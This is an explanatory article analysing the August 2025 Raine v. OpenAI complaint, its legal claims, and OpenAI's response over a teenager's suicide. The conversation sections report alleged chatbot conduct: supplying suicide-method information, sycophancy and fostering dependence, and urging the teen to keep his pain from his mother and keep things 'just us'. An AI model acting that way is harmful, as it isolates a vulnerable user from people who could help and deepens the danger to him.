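# The Original Complaint in Raine v. OpenAI (August 2025) and Its Claims

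## The lawsuit, its parties and the legal terms it uses

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. They are suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whose names they did not yet know. Their 39-page complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed the model behind it to market. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. People in crisis in the United States can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

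The case drew notice partly because it appeared to be the first of its kind against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it that way on the day of filing, as did NBC News and the New York Times, according to Newser's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Teen Son's Death* (2025). The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), more narrowly calls it the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI. It was first only for OpenAI, since a mother had already sued another chatbot maker, Character.AI, in 2024. Many more suits against OpenAI have followed. By 1 December 2026 the San Francisco court was handling 33 of them together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court has yet to decide the Raines' case.

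### What a complaint is

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In it, the plaintiffs (the people suing) set out the facts they allege, the legal claims they think those facts support, and what they want the court to order. California lawyers call each legal claim a "cause of action". The case begins when a clerk files the complaint, before any judge has checked the allegations or the other side has answered them.

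The Raines begin their complaint with the standard statement that they plead from personal knowledge about their own lives and actions, and "upon information and belief" about everything else. The second phrase tells the court that they have grounds for thinking something true but did not witness it. Matthew and Maria Raine know at first hand what their son was like at home, but they were not there when OpenAI settled the launch date of its model. Their allegations about that decision come largely from press reports, public remarks by former employees and OpenAI's own publications. Their lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), says the Raines "expect to submit evidence" that OpenAI's safety team objected to the model's release.

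Adam's parents discovered his conversations with ChatGPT only after his death, as Newser reported, and they quote from them at length. A quotation from a chat log is stronger evidence than a belief about what executives decided, but the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote, and OpenAI challenged that choice in a November 2025 court filing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's argument that a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he ever used it. OpenAI's assertions need proof as much as the Raines' do.

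An allegation becomes an established fact in the case when the defendant admits it or when a jury or judge finds it proved, which in a civil case generally means more likely than not. The Raines have asked for a jury. Before trial, a defendant in California can file a demurrer, which argues that a claim fails in law even if everything alleged is true. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true when ruling on a demurrer, so a ruling that lets the claim proceed does not establish those facts.

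The legal statements in a complaint also call for caution, because they are the plaintiffs' position. For example, the Raines write that ChatGPT "is a product subject to California strict products liability law", but OpenAI disputes this.

### The defendants and the lawyers

The Raines sue three OpenAI companies and ascribe a different role to each. OpenAI, Inc. is the nonprofit parent. They allege that it governs the organisation, set its safety mission and publishes the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The nonprofit has since been renamed OpenAI Foundation, according to a later case linked in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI OpCo, LLC is the for-profit subsidiary that, they allege, built, marketed and sold ChatGPT and ran the paid ChatGPT Plus subscription that Adam had. OpenAI Holdings, LLC owns the core technology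 and, they allege, profits from it.

Of the three, OpenAI OpCo looks most like a manufacturer in the ordinary sense, but the Raines do not rely on how the work was divided. In the product claims, they allege that the defendants collectively "designed, manufactured, licensed, distributed, marketed, and sold" ChatGPT. Read literally, this wording includes the unnamed investors. They also ask for judgment against all the defendants "jointly and severally", which means they could collect the full sum from any defendant the court holds liable.

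The Raines are suing Altman as an individual. A chief executive is not personally liable for everything his company does, so they allege that he himself knowingly moved up the model's 2024 launch and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. They name him in every claim except the one they bring against the companies alone under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

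The remaining twenty defendants are placeholders. "John Doe Employees 1-10" stands for current or former executives, managers and engineers who, the Raines allege, authorised cuts to safety testing, overrode advice to delay the launch or prioritised features that kept users engaged over suicide prevention. "John Doe Investors 1-10" stands for people or firms that allegedly pressed OpenAI to release the model sooner, knowing that this would shorten the testing. The Raines say they will amend the complaint once they learn the names. They describe Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI but do not name Microsoft as a defendant in this complaint.

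The family lives in Orange County, in Southern California, but sued in San Francisco, where the companies have their principal place of business and where the complaint says Altman lives.

Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project represent the Raines. Edelson PC is a plaintiffs' firm with offices in Chicago and San Francisco, and its founder, Jay Edelson, is known for privacy and technology cases. The Tech Justice Law Project, directed by Meetali Jain, brings lawsuits and campaigns on harms from technology, and had earlier helped file the first suits against Character.AI. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's release, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, supplies technical expertise, and the Raines have set up a foundation in Adam's name to teach teenagers and parents about the risks of AI.

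### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

ChatGPT is the service that people open in an app or a browser. GPT-4o is one of a succession of models, the trained systems that produce ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and the conversations at issue, which began that September, were with this model. OpenAI had released GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, before the Raines sued, but the family alleged that minors could still use GPT-4o.

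The Raines object to some features of the model's own replies, such as their flattery and their imitation of human feeling. They also object to the product built around the model, which remembered past conversations by default and lacked age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI scored Adam's messages for signs of self-harm with a separate classifier that it calls the Moderation API, which does not write replies.

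The complaint does not consistently distinguish ChatGPT from GPT-4o. It sometimes uses the name "ChatGPT-4o", and it alleges both that ChatGPT is the product and that the "GPT-4o model or unit" was defective. A court that has to decide what the alleged product is, and whether it is a product at all, may need to be more exact.

### Defects, warnings and carelessness

The Raines' first four claims combine two distinctions, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a company sells a bicycle whose brakes lose most of their grip in the rain, and a rider crashes on a wet road.

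The rider might complain about the design. A design defect is a flaw in the product as its maker intended it, so every bicycle of that model has it, unlike a bad cable on a single machine. California has two tests for it, and a plaintiff can rely on either:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Most riders expect brakes to work in the rain.
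- Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the danger in the design outweighs its benefits. The brakes may be light and cheap, but that counts for less if the company already fits a safer kind to its other bicycles.

The Raines say that GPT-4o fails both. Their argument on the second is similar to the bicycle one, since they allege that OpenAI could already cut off conversations and did so to protect copyright.

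Or the rider might claim failure to warn, which means that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew of, or could have known of given the science of the time. If its engineers knew that stopping distances triple in the wet and the manual doesn't mention this, the rider has a failure-to-warn claim regardless of how a court judges the brakes themselves.

The other distinction is how much the rider must prove about the company's behaviour. Under strict product liability, the rider must show that the bicycle was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the injury, but need not show that the company was careless. A maker that tested its brakes for years can still lose. Under negligence, the rider must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a wet-weather test that a careful maker would have run. The difference is greatest for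 design claims. A strict claim for failure to warn is much closer to negligence because it still depends on what the maker knew or could have known.

The two distinctions together give four possible claims, and the Raines bring all of them: strict liability for the design, strict liability for the missing warning, negligence in the design, and negligence in the missing warning. Strict liability requires them to prove less, but it applies to products. A bicycle is clearly a product, but OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, as Focal News reported. If a court agreed, the strict liability claims would be at risk, though a company that provides a service can still be negligent.

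### Wrongful death and survival

If the rider dies of the injuries a week later, both the rider and the family have suffered losses. The rider's are a week of pain, hospital bills and lost wages. California law treats the rider's losses and the family's as separate claims, one belonging to the rider and the other to the family.

A wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives and compensates them "for losses they personally suffered", as the law firm WSHB puts it in *California's Survival Damages Sunset*. Under the California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure § 377.60*, a surviving spouse or domestic partner and children can bring the claim. If there are no surviving descendants, so can those who would inherit if the person left no will. Adam was 16 and had no spouse or children, so his parents can sue. The Raines seek compensation for the loss of his love, companionship and support,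 for funeral and burial costs, and for the household help and money he would have given them as he grew up.

A survival action is a claim that belonged to the dead person and survives their death. Under California law, a person's right to sue "is not lost by reason of the person's death" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 29 (Laird)*, 2025). The claim passes to a "successor in interest", who takes the dead person's place (Daily Journal, *Survivors will no longer recover pain and suffering damages*). The successor can recover only for harm that the person suffered before death. Under the California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure section 377.34*, the recovery can include punitive damages, which a court awards to punish and deter, if the person could have won them while alive.

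The Raines sue both as Adam's parents and as his successors in interest because neither capacity lets them recover for the whole loss. As parents they can recover for what his death took from them, but they can recover for what he went through only as his successors in interest. They ask for punitive damages only in that second capacity. They bring the first five of the seven claims on Adam's behalf, and the seventh, headed "Survival Action", gathers those five together. Only the sixth, for wrongful death, is their own.

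The filing date affects how much Adam's claims could be worth. The only economic loss the Raines specify for him is the monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus, so without damages for pain and suffering, compensation for his claims might be very small. California's long-standing rule was that plaintiffs could not recover those damages in a survival action. The legislature suspended that rule in *SB447* for suits filed from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025, and the Raines filed about four months before the period ended. The legislature did not extend the period, so the old rule is now back. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), plaintiffs who missed the deadline cannot avoid the rule by amending an earlier suit.

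## What the complaint alleges happened between May 2024 and April 2025

The Raines trace their son's death to a decision OpenAI made in the spring of 2024, months before he began using ChatGPT regularly.

### The launch of GPT-4o

According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. When Altman learned that Google would present a new version of its Gemini model on 14 May, he moved the launch up to 13 May. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date. They also allege that Altman refused the extra red teaming that safety staff wanted, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

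As evidence, the complaint cites remarks and resignations by OpenAI staff. An unnamed employee said that OpenAI planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The company's preparedness team conceded that the testing was "squeezed". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, left a few days later and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

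These remarks are decent evidence that OpenAI hurried, but weaker evidence that it hurried the tests that would have caught a danger to a suicidal teenager. The Raines describe the preparedness team as evaluating catastrophic risks and Leike's team as working to prevent AI from causing catastrophic harm to humanity. Neither job obviously includes checking how a chatbot answers a distressed 16-year-old. The Raines attribute the one-week figure to unnamed "reports", and they infer from the timing of the resignations that the launch caused them. OpenAI's internal test records could fill these gaps or show that the Raines are wrong.

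At a TED event on 11 April 2025, the day Adam died, Altman said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

### Features that allegedly kept Adam talking

The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to deepen users' dependence and lengthen their sessions. Its memory feature saved details from conversations and used them in later ones. OpenAI turned it on by default, and Adam left it on. The Raines say the system built a psychiatric profile of him, including his beliefs, values and tastes, and tailored its replies to it. The model also wrote in the first person and expressed sympathy, which they argue teenagers struggle to distinguish from real care. It flattered users and agreed with them (sycophancy), and often ended replies by offering to keep talking. Adam and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages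 a day.

The Raines write that OpenAI introduced memory "through GPT-4o", but the feature is older than the model. OpenAI began testing it with some users in February 2024 and opened it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers in late April, about two weeks before GPT-4o launched. The discrepancy matters little, since Adam had both the model and the feature by the time the conversations began.

The Raines make a more important mistake when they quote OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this at the end of April 2025 about an update that it had released on 25 April and then withdrawn. Adam had died two weeks before that release, so the admission concerns a later version than any he used. His chat log is better evidence of how GPT-4o responded to him.

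The Raines infer from the pattern of GPT-4o's replies that OpenAI gave it a memory and a warm manner in order to make people dependent. Nobody seriously disputes that it had these features, but both have ordinary uses.

### The alleged conflict in the Model Spec

The Raines say the rushed launch also forced OpenAI to write contradictory rules. They say the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they intended. They call this an impossible task, because ChatGPT had to refuse suicide requests but wasn't allowed to find out whether a request was about suicide.

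The rules the complaint describes come from more than one edition of the Model Spec. The first edition, dated 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, contains "assume best intentions" but no ban on asking about intent (OpenAI, 2024). It tells the model to ask clarifying questions when a request is markedly unclear, and OpenAI listed that among the default behaviours when it introduced the document. The ban appears in the edition published on 12 February 2025, which says the model "should never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) calls that edition "a major update". A rushed launch in May 2024 is a poor explanation for a rule that OpenAI published nine months later.

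The ban also appears in a section on illicit behaviour, whose examples involve a user asking about a bomb. Self-harm has its own section, which states that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and shows it declining a direct request. The Raines complain that OpenAI told the model merely to "try" to prevent harm, but that word comes from a neighbouring section on imminent physical dangers, such as gas leaks and unsafe chainsaw use. The conflict is weaker still in the 2024 edition, because the prohibition on enabling self-harm is a firm rule and the assumption of good intentions is only a default.

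Still, the February edition gives the Raines' argument some support. OpenAI published it before the gravest conversations, in March and April 2025, and a model trained to think well of its users might do so where OpenAI did not intend it. Both editions also tell the model not to "change or quit the conversation" in discussions of mental health, an instruction that supports the Raines' case better than the one they chose. The Raines say the chatbot should have ended conversations about suicide, and a chatbot that follows this instruction will not do that. They gave the instruction a much larger role when they amended the complaint in October 2025.

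It is unclear how much either edition of the Model Spec influenced Adam's conversations. The 2024 edition describes itself as guidance for the researchers and data labellers who prepare training examples. OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts of it came from earlier training guidance. The Raines' statement that the model "was programmed to ignore" the signs of Adam's intent goes further than these documents do.

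### The safety scores

On 7 August 2025, less than three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI published the GPT-5 System Card, which reports test results for GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. The Raines point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when each test was a conversation with several turns. They conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated questions, although it had built the model for long conversations.

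OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same month, confirms both figures and adds a score of 84.9% for multi-turn conversations in which users express an intent to harm themselves. The tests measure whether the model avoids giving a disallowed answer, although the Raines describe the scores as success in "identifying" such content. A score of 73.5% therefore means that GPT-4o gave a disallowed answer in roughly a quarter of the test conversations about self-harm instructions.

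The number of turns may not have caused the drop, because the second set of tests was also harder. OpenAI described it as "a new, more challenging evaluation set". In a 2026 system card, OpenAI explained that it had built tests of this kind around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The 73.5% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT gave dangerous answers in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm.

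The comparison with other models is more damaging to OpenAI, because GPT-4o was clearly worse than what the company could build by October 2025. On the multi-turn test for self-harm instructions, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scored 90.1%. OpenAI reported 80.5% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 89.0% for the version it released that October.

OpenAI introduced the harder tests with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, after Adam's death, so the 73.5% score cannot show that the company "actively concealed" a known weakness at the May 2024 launch. It could support a claim that OpenAI should have run such tests earlier. In an August 2025 blog post quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI also acknowledged the general problem that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges.

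### The conversations

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. He asked about universities and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine. In October he used it to learn the rules for teenage drivers.

In late autumn 2024, Adam began to write to ChatGPT about loneliness and anxiety, and about feeling nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. It answered sympathetically and invited him to say more. The Raines object that it never suggested talking to a mental health professional. In December he told it that he had thoughts of suicide, and it replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people had similar thoughts. The Raines see this as reassurance when a person would have been alarmed.

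The complaint alleges that from January 2025, ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about ways to end his life, sometimes together with crisis resources. At least once, it resisted at first and then answered when he pressed. The complaint also describes four suicide attempts in March and early April, and says Adam told ChatGPT about all of them. Even in the Raines' account, ChatGPT's responses were mixed. After one attempt it warned him that he was in serious danger, and after another it gave first-aid advice and suggested medical attention. But it stopped pressing him when he played down an injury, and it never ended the conversation.

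Some of the most serious allegations concern Adam's family. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam he had been shown, while ChatGPT had seen everything. In late March, after a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was "wise" for now to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it urged him not to leave anything that would alert them. It then offered to help him think about whom he might safely talk to, or to keep the matter "just here, just us".

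The Raines allege that in the days before their son died, the chatbot discussed his plans approvingly and offered to help him write a note to his parents. They say that on his last night it advised him on taking alcohol from their cabinet and answered practical questions about his preparations, but also invited him to talk. His mother found him a few hours later.

The complaint gives two dates for the chatbot's offer to draft a suicide note. The introduction puts it five days before Adam's death, but the detailed account puts it in the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. Both passages quote the same sentence from the chatbot, so they appear to describe a single exchange. The timestamps in the chat log should show which date is correct. The date affects how long OpenAI had to respond before Adam's death.

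### The monitoring figures

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked this decline "in real-time". They say the Moderation API flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. By March, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. Over the whole period, he mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times.

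Fortune (2025) attributed the 377 flags to OpenAI's systems, and the Raines' wording encourages that reading. But the Raines present the numbers as an "analysis" of what the systems recorded, without saying who did it. Anyone with the chat log could count how often a word appears. The confidence scores could also come from outside OpenAI, because the company lets other developers run text and images through the Moderation API. When the Raines sued, they had Adam's chats but had not yet been able to obtain OpenAI's internal records through the court. So the numbers seem to me more likely to come from a later analysis by the plaintiffs' side than from OpenAI's live records, though the complaint leaves both possibilities open.

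If OpenAI's systems produced these scores while Adam was typing, the company had mounting warnings about a 16-year-old and did not act on them. If the plaintiffs produced them afterwards, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, which is weaker evidence that it knew. The Raines use the conditional when they discuss analysis of whole conversations, which they say "would have revealed" the warning signs.

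More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50% or less. The 1,275 mentions of suicide may include warnings against it and references to the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, whose name contains the word.

The Raines allege that the Moderation API scored the last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, at 0% for self-harm risk. That score is hard to reconcile with their claim that OpenAI's system "had every capability needed" to identify a user in crisis, and with the accuracy of "up to 99.8%" that they cite from OpenAI's documentation. Accuracy also counts correct results on harmless messages, so a classifier can score very high and still miss many of the rare messages that indicate risk.

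However, the 0% score may help the Raines argue that the safety system was badly designed. The chatbot's written reply showed that the model had recognised what the photograph meant, even though the separate classifier had not. Months of earlier messages were also evidence of the danger. A system that judged each item alone could miss a danger that was obvious from the conversation. But the argument that OpenAI built an inadequate detector is hard to combine with the argument that it had an excellent one and ignored it.

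### OpenAI's account of the same conversations

OpenAI described the chat log differently in its court filing of 25 November 2025. It counted more than 100 referrals to help, including suggestions to turn to "trusted individuals" as well as crisis resources (Claims Journal, 2025). The Washington Post, using account data from the family's lawyers, counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The counts could both be right, since OpenAI's covers more than warnings. Adam's father saw help-line messages "again and again" in the log, according to a New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Both sides therefore agree that the chatbot often pointed Adam towards help, but they disagree about how much that mattered if it then continued the conversation and gave him the information anyway.

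In one of the Raines' own excerpts, Adam tells ChatGPT that he has had suicidal thoughts since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's point that these thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that, by Adam's own account, he had obtained information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website. This may weaken the allegation that he depended on ChatGPT for that information, but it does not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT also supplied it.

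According to OpenAI, Adam also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored. His messages are evidence of how he felt, but they do not establish what those people saw or understood. The complaint includes one such moment, when he tried to let his mother notice an injury and told the chatbot that she had said nothing. The Raines stress the chatbot's reply that she was the one person who should have been paying attention and that he was not invisible to it. Someone who already feels unseen may be especially vulnerable to a reply like that, so the facts OpenAI cites do not rule out the Raines' account, though they make it harder to judge how much ChatGPT added to the danger.

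OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) calls the quoted excerpts "selective portions" of the chats. They are certainly cut, since many of the chatbot's replies contain ellipses and, in one place, a bracketed note replaces a message containing crisis resources. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. On 17 December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

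## The seven legal claims filed in August 2025 and the objections to them

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines base all seven claims on the same account of how OpenAI built ChatGPT, what it failed to tell people about it, and what followed. Each claim relies on a different legal rule.

| Claim | Who sues whom | What the Raines must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict liability, design | Parents in Adam's place, against all defendants | ChatGPT is a product, its design was defective, and the defect was a substantial factor in the harm |
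| 2. Strict liability, warning | Same | It had known or knowable dangers that ordinary users would miss, and the lack of a warning was a substantial factor |
| 3. Negligence, design | Same | The defendants owed Adam reasonable care in the design and did not take it, and this was a substantial factor |
| 4. Negligence, warning | Same | As in claim 3, but for the warnings |
| 5. Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | Parents in Adam's place, against the three OpenAI companies | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice cost Adam money |
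| 6. Wrongful death | Parents for themselves, against all defendants | A wrongful act or neglect caused Adam's death, and they suffered losses |
| 7. Survival | Parents in Adam's place, against all defendants | One of claims 1 to 5 |

For wrongful death, the Raines rely on the same alleged defects, missing warnings and carelessness as in the first four claims.

### The design claim and the copyright comparison

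The Raines allege three design defects in GPT-4o: conflicting rules that kept it from recognising suicide planning, features that made users dependent on it, and the lack of any mechanism that automatically ended conversations about self-harm. California's two tests for design defects are easiest to apply to the third, because the Raines say OpenAI already had such a mechanism for copyright.

Under the consumer-expectation test, the Raines argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give him detailed instructions and encouragement in a crisis. Few jurors would disagree, but this expectation concerns what the chatbot tells a child. It does not show that people expect the chatbot to end the conversation, and some might expect it to keep talking while pointing him to help.

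Under the risk-benefit test, the jury would consider whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule helps the Raines because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about alternative designs.

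As proof of feasibility, the plaintiffs allege that when users ask for copyrighted material, ChatGPT will "refuse these requests and stop the conversation". Their examples show ChatGPT refusing requests but not stopping the conversation. In one, it declines to supply the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI. In the other, it declines to make an image of a public figure for Adam, citing its content policy rather than copyright, and then offers to help with something else. The plaintiffs also cite a transcript from a copyright case in which OpenAI explained that the system "will stop" when an answer would risk harm, but this also means that it withholds the answer, not that it ends the conversation.

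So the comparison supports a narrower alternative, in which GPT-4o refuses to give information about suicide methods as firmly as it refuses to reproduce a book. OpenAI could reply that it had trained the model to do that, and the Raines' own figures show that the model scored perfectly on single requests for self-harm instructions. The Raines' main objection is that the refusals gave way in long conversations, but they do not say whether the copyright refusals held up any better.

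A closer precedent for a cut-off was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and in 2023 sometimes ended conversations and made users start again. The feasibility of a cut-off may still be disputed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs, because nobody programs a particular reply. This is a fair objection for the model's wording but a much weaker one for a cut-off, which could be ordinary code that acts on a classifier's score.

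The disadvantages of cutting off conversations are harder to dismiss. By the complaint's figures, 23 of Adam's messages could have triggered a cut-off set at 90% confidence, and 181 could have triggered one set at 50%. The lower setting would also have cut off more people who were in no danger, such as a student writing about a novel or someone grieving for a friend. His last photograph scored 0%, so it would not have triggered either. A cut-off also ends helpful replies along with harmful ones, including the advice to seek medical attention that ChatGPT gave Adam after one attempt. Firmly refusing to discuss methods while leaving the conversation open would avoid much of this harm, and I think it is the stronger alternative for the Raines to argue.

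### What a warning would have changed

The Raines say OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependence, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and the special dangers to minors. They say a careful company would also have set clear age restrictions, told people not to substitute the chatbot for human relationships, and advised parents on how to monitor their children's use.

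Adam's parents allege that warnings would have made him more sceptical and allowed them to prevent or supervise his use of ChatGPT. The second allegation is more convincing. Adam kept using the chatbot despite its repeated crisis messages, so a notice about dependence might not have stopped him, but his parents had seen none of those messages.

Adam Raine's parents might not have seen a warning even if OpenAI had provided one. The same problem arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida brought by the mother of a teenage Character.AI user who died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the warning claim proceed because the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the service would have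 seen the warning.

A California judge has since left a similar dispute to a jury. K.G.M., a young woman, sued several social media companies, and Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference because she had never read Instagram's terms of service. Her expert replied that warnings should be large and prominent, and her mother testified that she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone" had she known of the harms. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) treats this evidence as enough for a trial. The Raines will probably need similar testimony, because they allege only in general terms that a warning would have enabled them to act.

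The plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger. As evidence of this, they offer a weak exhibit in which they quote Altman as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". He said this on a podcast in July 2025, three months after Adam died, and the second remark was about whether such conversations should have the same legal confidentiality as those with a therapist.

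### Negligence and malice

To prove negligence, the Raines must first show that OpenAI owed a duty of care. They say it owed one to all foreseeable users and could foresee that vulnerable teenagers would turn to a humanlike chatbot in a crisis. They allege that OpenAI breached this duty by putting engagement ahead of safety, giving the model conflicting rules and launching it over the objections of safety staff. They say a reasonable company would have tested the model thoroughly and built in age checks, parental controls and hard stops for conversations about suicide.

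California law does not generally oblige people to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. That decision weakens the Raines' argument that OpenAI should have alerted Adam's parents or got him human help. It has less bearing on their allegation that ChatGPT made the danger worse, because the duty not to create a risk is broader than any duty to rescue.

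Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued, in a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI would find it harder to argue ignorance about Adam, who told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and attempts, although people at OpenAI did not necessarily know what the software had recorded.

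Both negligence claims accuse the defendants of "oppression and malice". Negligence does not require either, but California law allows punitive damages only for oppression, fraud or malice, and requires clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. To win punitive damages from a company, a plaintiff must tie that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent, which is one reason Altman's alleged decision to overrule his safety staff is important. The Raines would have to show that he knew he was endangering users like Adam. Evidence that OpenAI hurried its tests for catastrophic risks does not prove that he knew this.

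### The Unfair Competition Law claim

Under the UCL, a practice need only be unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, but the Raines allege all three.

A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks another law, and the Raines cite two. Section 401(a) of the Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. The Business and Professions Code forbids practising psychology without a licence, and the Raines say ChatGPT did this by using open-ended questions and "clinical empathy" to change how Adam felt and behaved.

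The Raines argue that OpenAI acted unfairly by undermining the policy behind the licensing laws and exploiting teenagers' psychology, and that the harm outweighed any benefit. They also cite a state law that generally requires a parent's involvement in a minor's counselling. But the same law lets children of 12 and over consent to counselling themselves if a professional judges them mature enough, which weakens the argument. Their fraud allegation is that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while hiding how often its safeguards failed.

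A private person can sue under the UCL only after losing money or property. Adam had paid a monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus since at least January 2025. Without those small payments, the Raines might lack standing to bring this claim or to seek the changes to ChatGPT that they request under it.

The word "deliberately" is an obvious difficulty for the Penal Code argument. The Raines write that GPT-4o acted "knowing" the effect of its advice and that any human being would face prosecution for the same conduct. But they are suing companies, and a company's intentions are normally those of the people who run it. The complaint does not allege that anyone at OpenAI read Adam's messages and decided to encourage him. It alleges that executives chose to launch early and build an engaging product. That could be reckless, but deliberately taking a risk that someone will come to harm is different from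 deliberately encouraging a person's suicide. To find that OpenAI deliberately encouraged Adam's suicide, a court would have to attribute the software's apparent purpose to the company, which would be a large step under a criminal statute.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, does not obviously close that gap either. The law stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not establish intent, and it leaves other defences such as causation in place. It took effect after the Raines sued, so a court may have to decide whether it applies to their case.

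Some court will probably consider the argument. Four related suits against OpenAI use section 401(a) to support negligence claims, according to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The licensing theory has also appeared in a later suit, which accuses ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the Raines lost on both statutes, they could still rely on the unfair and fraudulent prongs.

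### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI's filings in the coordinated San Francisco cases call ChatGPT "a software-based service", as National Law Review notes.

The most detailed California ruling on a similar argument favours OpenAI. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), young people claimed that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted them. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court held that the platforms were not products, because they were intangible and adapted to each user, whereas both defect tests depend on a product being static and having a well-defined function. She reasoned that people agree a lawn mower should cut grass and not feet, but a grandmother, a business and a teenager want different things from a social network. It did not matter that the companies called their platforms "products" in other settings.

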